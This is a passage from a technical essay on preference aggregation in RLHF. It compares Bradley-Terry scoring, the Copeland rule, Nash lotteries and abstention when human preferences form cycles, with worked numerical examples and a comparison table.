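### What one label per pair can guarantee

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, reach a more favorable conclusion from different assumptions. They let every response have its own score and assume that exactly one person labels each pair. Bradley-Terry training then ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and matches the full majority ranking if there is one. The proof works because each label is a complete win or a complete loss, so a response that beats all the others has the most wins, and no other response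 can overtake it by winning by larger margins.

They offer this as an explanation for RLHF's success in practice. But with one label per pair, the "majority" is a single person, so the theorem protects the winner in the dataset, which may differ from the winner in the population. In the X example, X wins all three of its labels only 17 percent of the time (0.55³). A does so 19 percent of the time, so the theorem is more likely to protect A than X. In 52 percent of datasets, no response wins all its labels. The theorem also needs a label for every pair, but many datasets have only one pair per prompt.

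Pareto optimality fails under the same assumptions. If the three labels on A, B and C form a cycle, A and B get equal scores even though every label comparing them favors A.

When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing their labels with a single majority verdict before training. This ranks responses by how many other responses they beat, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. If every labeler has a complete, consistent ranking, the resulting ranking satisfies Pareto optimality and majority consistency. *Differential Voting* (2026) argues more generally that the choice of loss determines which voting rule a reward model follows.

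In the X example, Copeland puts X first with three wins and leaves A, B and C tied with one each. That restores containment but gives up honest confidence. X now appears to win every comparison, so training keeps increasing its lead, although only 55 percent of people prefer it. Copeland doesn't always contain a cycle either. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and then three near copies of B that form their own cycle replace B. A now has three wins, each copy has two and C has one, so the copies turn a three-way tie into a victory for A.

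Copeland's guarantees also depend on being able to give each option any score. Ge and colleagues prove that when scores are weighted sums of fixed features, any rule that uses only which option the majority prefers in each pair must sometimes violate Pareto optimality. They propose a more complicated version of Copeland that satisfies both axioms by requiring the result to respect unanimous preferences.

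### How much users can lose

Win rates record how many people prefer a response but not how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss in average benefit instead. They assume that each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and follows their own Bradley-Terry model:

P(user prefers x to y) = σ( k × [u(x) − u(y)] )

A larger k makes users' choices more reliable. Distortion is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, for the worst possible population and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

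Some distortion is unavoidable. If each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

The Nash lottery matches this bound. The table shows what it guarantees.

| k | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion | Share of the best average utility guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
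| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

The guarantee gets worse as users become more reliable, because reliable choices reveal less about the strength of a preference. Suppose k is 10, and 55 percent of users value A at 0.3 and B at 0, while the other 45 percent value A at 0 and B at 1. About 52 percent of comparisons favor A, so the lottery always gives A, which has an average utility of 0.165. B's average utility is 0.45, about 2.7 times as high.

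RLHF has weaker guarantees than Nash learning. If the policy can move as far as it likes from the reference model, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about k and at most on the order of k². If a limit on KL divergence keeps the policy near the reference model, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. If the two responses in a pair are also not sampled independently, the distortion can be unbounded whatever the value of k. Nash learning keeps its distortion to about k/2 in all these settings, measured against the best policy within the same KL limit. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

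This is the strongest formal argument for using a Nash lottery to limit loss and avoid dependence on sampling. But it covers only the worst-case population, so it doesn't show that RLHF usually performs badly. It also assumes that each user has consistent utilities, so it applies to cycles caused by disagreement between people but not to circular preferences within one person.

### Comparing four approaches

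The table below compares the main approaches on all six criteria. The judgments assume that the preference data is accurate. For the lottery, they also assume that the model can represent the preferences and that there is no KL penalty.

| | Scalar model with RLHF | Cycle-capable model with Nash lottery | Reversing the weakest preferences | Abstaining within cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional error | Yes, but the multiple grows as β shrinks | Yes for predictions, no for the policy | No | No, if a threshold decides when to abstain |
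| Containment | No | Yes in the X example | Yes in the X example | Yes, if other comparisons still count |
| Independence from sampling | No | Yes | Yes, if it uses percentages instead of label counts | Yes, if it uses percentages instead of label counts |
| Honest confidence | No | Yes for the model, but the user sees only one response | No | Yes, if it gives the reason |
| Limited loss | No | Yes, before the draw | Partly | Depends on what the system does instead |
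| Visible warning | No | Only if developers add one | Only if developers report the reversals | Yes, if the right people receive it |

A scalar model does best on proportional error, though it fails most of the other tests. The policy trained on it is less reassuring because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a fully optimized RLHF policy tends to settle on a single response whether or not there is a Condorcet winner.

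In a cycle of three, reversing the weakest preference does as well on limited loss as choosing any single response can. The response ranked first loses only the comparison that the method reversed, and because that was the weakest preference, no other response has a better worst-case win rate. In the 80 percent cycle, though, that win rate is only 0.2.

The lottery's weakness is that a small change in preferences can change its policy sharply. In the earlier cycle, 88 percent of people prefer A to B and 73 percent prefer B to C. If 49 percent prefer C to A, then A beats both alternatives and the lottery always gives A. If 51 percent prefer C to A, the lottery gives C 61 percent of the time, A 37 percent and B 2 percent. When two people in a hundred change their minds, most users therefore start receiving C, which 73 percent of people would exchange for B. The lottery's guarantee of winning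 half the time holds in both cases, so a developer who tracked only that number would see no problem. A KL penalty would make the change more gradual but weaken the guarantee.

### Where the criteria conflict

In a balanced cycle, no rule can choose a single response and treat all three equally. Suppose a rule chooses A. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, the table of preferences looks the same, so the rule must still choose the response labeled A, which was originally C. The rule's choice therefore depends on the names. Whichever response it chooses, it also overrides a majority that prefers another one.

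A rule that treats the options equally has to tie them, abstain or randomize. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proves that one version of the lottery passes the renaming test, because renaming the options changes only the names in the lottery. But a lottery that gives each of three responses equally often will give the same response to a repeated query only a third of the time. By HiLO's measure, its stability is 33 percent, while a policy that always gives A scores 100 percent. An engineer and a voting theorist could reasonably disagree about which policy fails more gracefully.

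Respecting every majority also conflicts with proportional error. Hollender and Kraiczy describe two groups of voters whose preferences point in different directions. Majority consistency requires the reward to follow the first group completely if it has 50.1 percent of the votes, and the second group completely if the first has 49.9 percent. They suggest that a compromise between the two directions would be better in many applications. A scalar model makes such compromises, which is also why it sometimes overrides a majority.

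Xiao and colleagues propose a different goal, called preference matching. If 60 percent of people prefer the first of two responses, the policy should give it 60 percent of the time, so that the minority isn't ignored. This policy's worst-case win rate is 0.46, compared with 0.5 for always giving the first response. Xiao and colleagues prove that a policy can match every pair only if a Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences. No such model fits a cycle, so developers who want proportional representation have to choose which pairs not to match.

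Leaving a pair undecided can avoid some of these conflicts. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) discusses Ranked Pairs, a voting rule that accepts majority preferences from strongest to weakest and skips any that would complete a cycle. In one example, the majority prefers C to A, but the preferences already accepted form a chain from A to C. Turning them into a full ranking would put A above C, against the majority. The rule can instead leave that pair undecided and let a separate procedure settle it. A reward model could also leave pairs undecided, but not if it represents preferences only by giving each response a single score.

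### Good enough, or a reason to stop

One view is that a consistent approximation is good enough. The measured cycles in chatbot votes are weak, and when each response is preferred to the next only 52 percent of the time, even the worst choice loses by 52 to 48. Gölz and colleagues show that no method can guarantee the best average outcome, so some error isn't a reason to reject scores. A single score also takes little computation, is easy to inspect and is stable from one query to the next.

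This view is reasonable for weak cycles, but the evidence doesn't show that all cycles are weak. The chatbot votes are averaged over many prompts, which could hide strong cycles on some of them. Xing adds that comparisons in which labelers miss a hidden flaw may be the most important for safety. The responses in those comparisons would get nearly equal scores, so optimization would not steer the model away from the flawed ones.

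The opposite view is that strong inconsistency should stop optimization, much as a distributed system stops when it loses its quorum. If people's answers don't identify a best response, training toward one creates a preference that nobody expressed. Deciding when to stop is difficult. Estimated cycle sums are almost never exactly zero, so a rule that stopped at any inconsistency would almost always stop. Such sums can't be computed at all for datasets with one pair per prompt, because these contain no loops, so a rule based on them would never be triggered. Stopping can also leave users worse off, because they still receive the reference model's responses, which may be worse than any response in the cycle.

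A partial stop would avoid most of these drawbacks. Developers could stop optimizing among the members of a strong cycle but keep training toward options outside it. In the X example, they would give A, B and C equal scores and score X higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β = 0.1 and an even starting mixture, the policy would output X 71 percent of the time and each of the others about 10 percent. Its worst-case win rate would be 0.49, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary scalar fit.

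To do this, developers need to know which options form the group, so they would have to collect labels on every pair in at least some sets of responses. They would also need to choose a threshold for how much conflict to accept. They might accept a policy that loses 60 to 40 against its strongest alternative on a matter of style, but a much weaker conflict over medical advice could justify passing the question to someone qualified.
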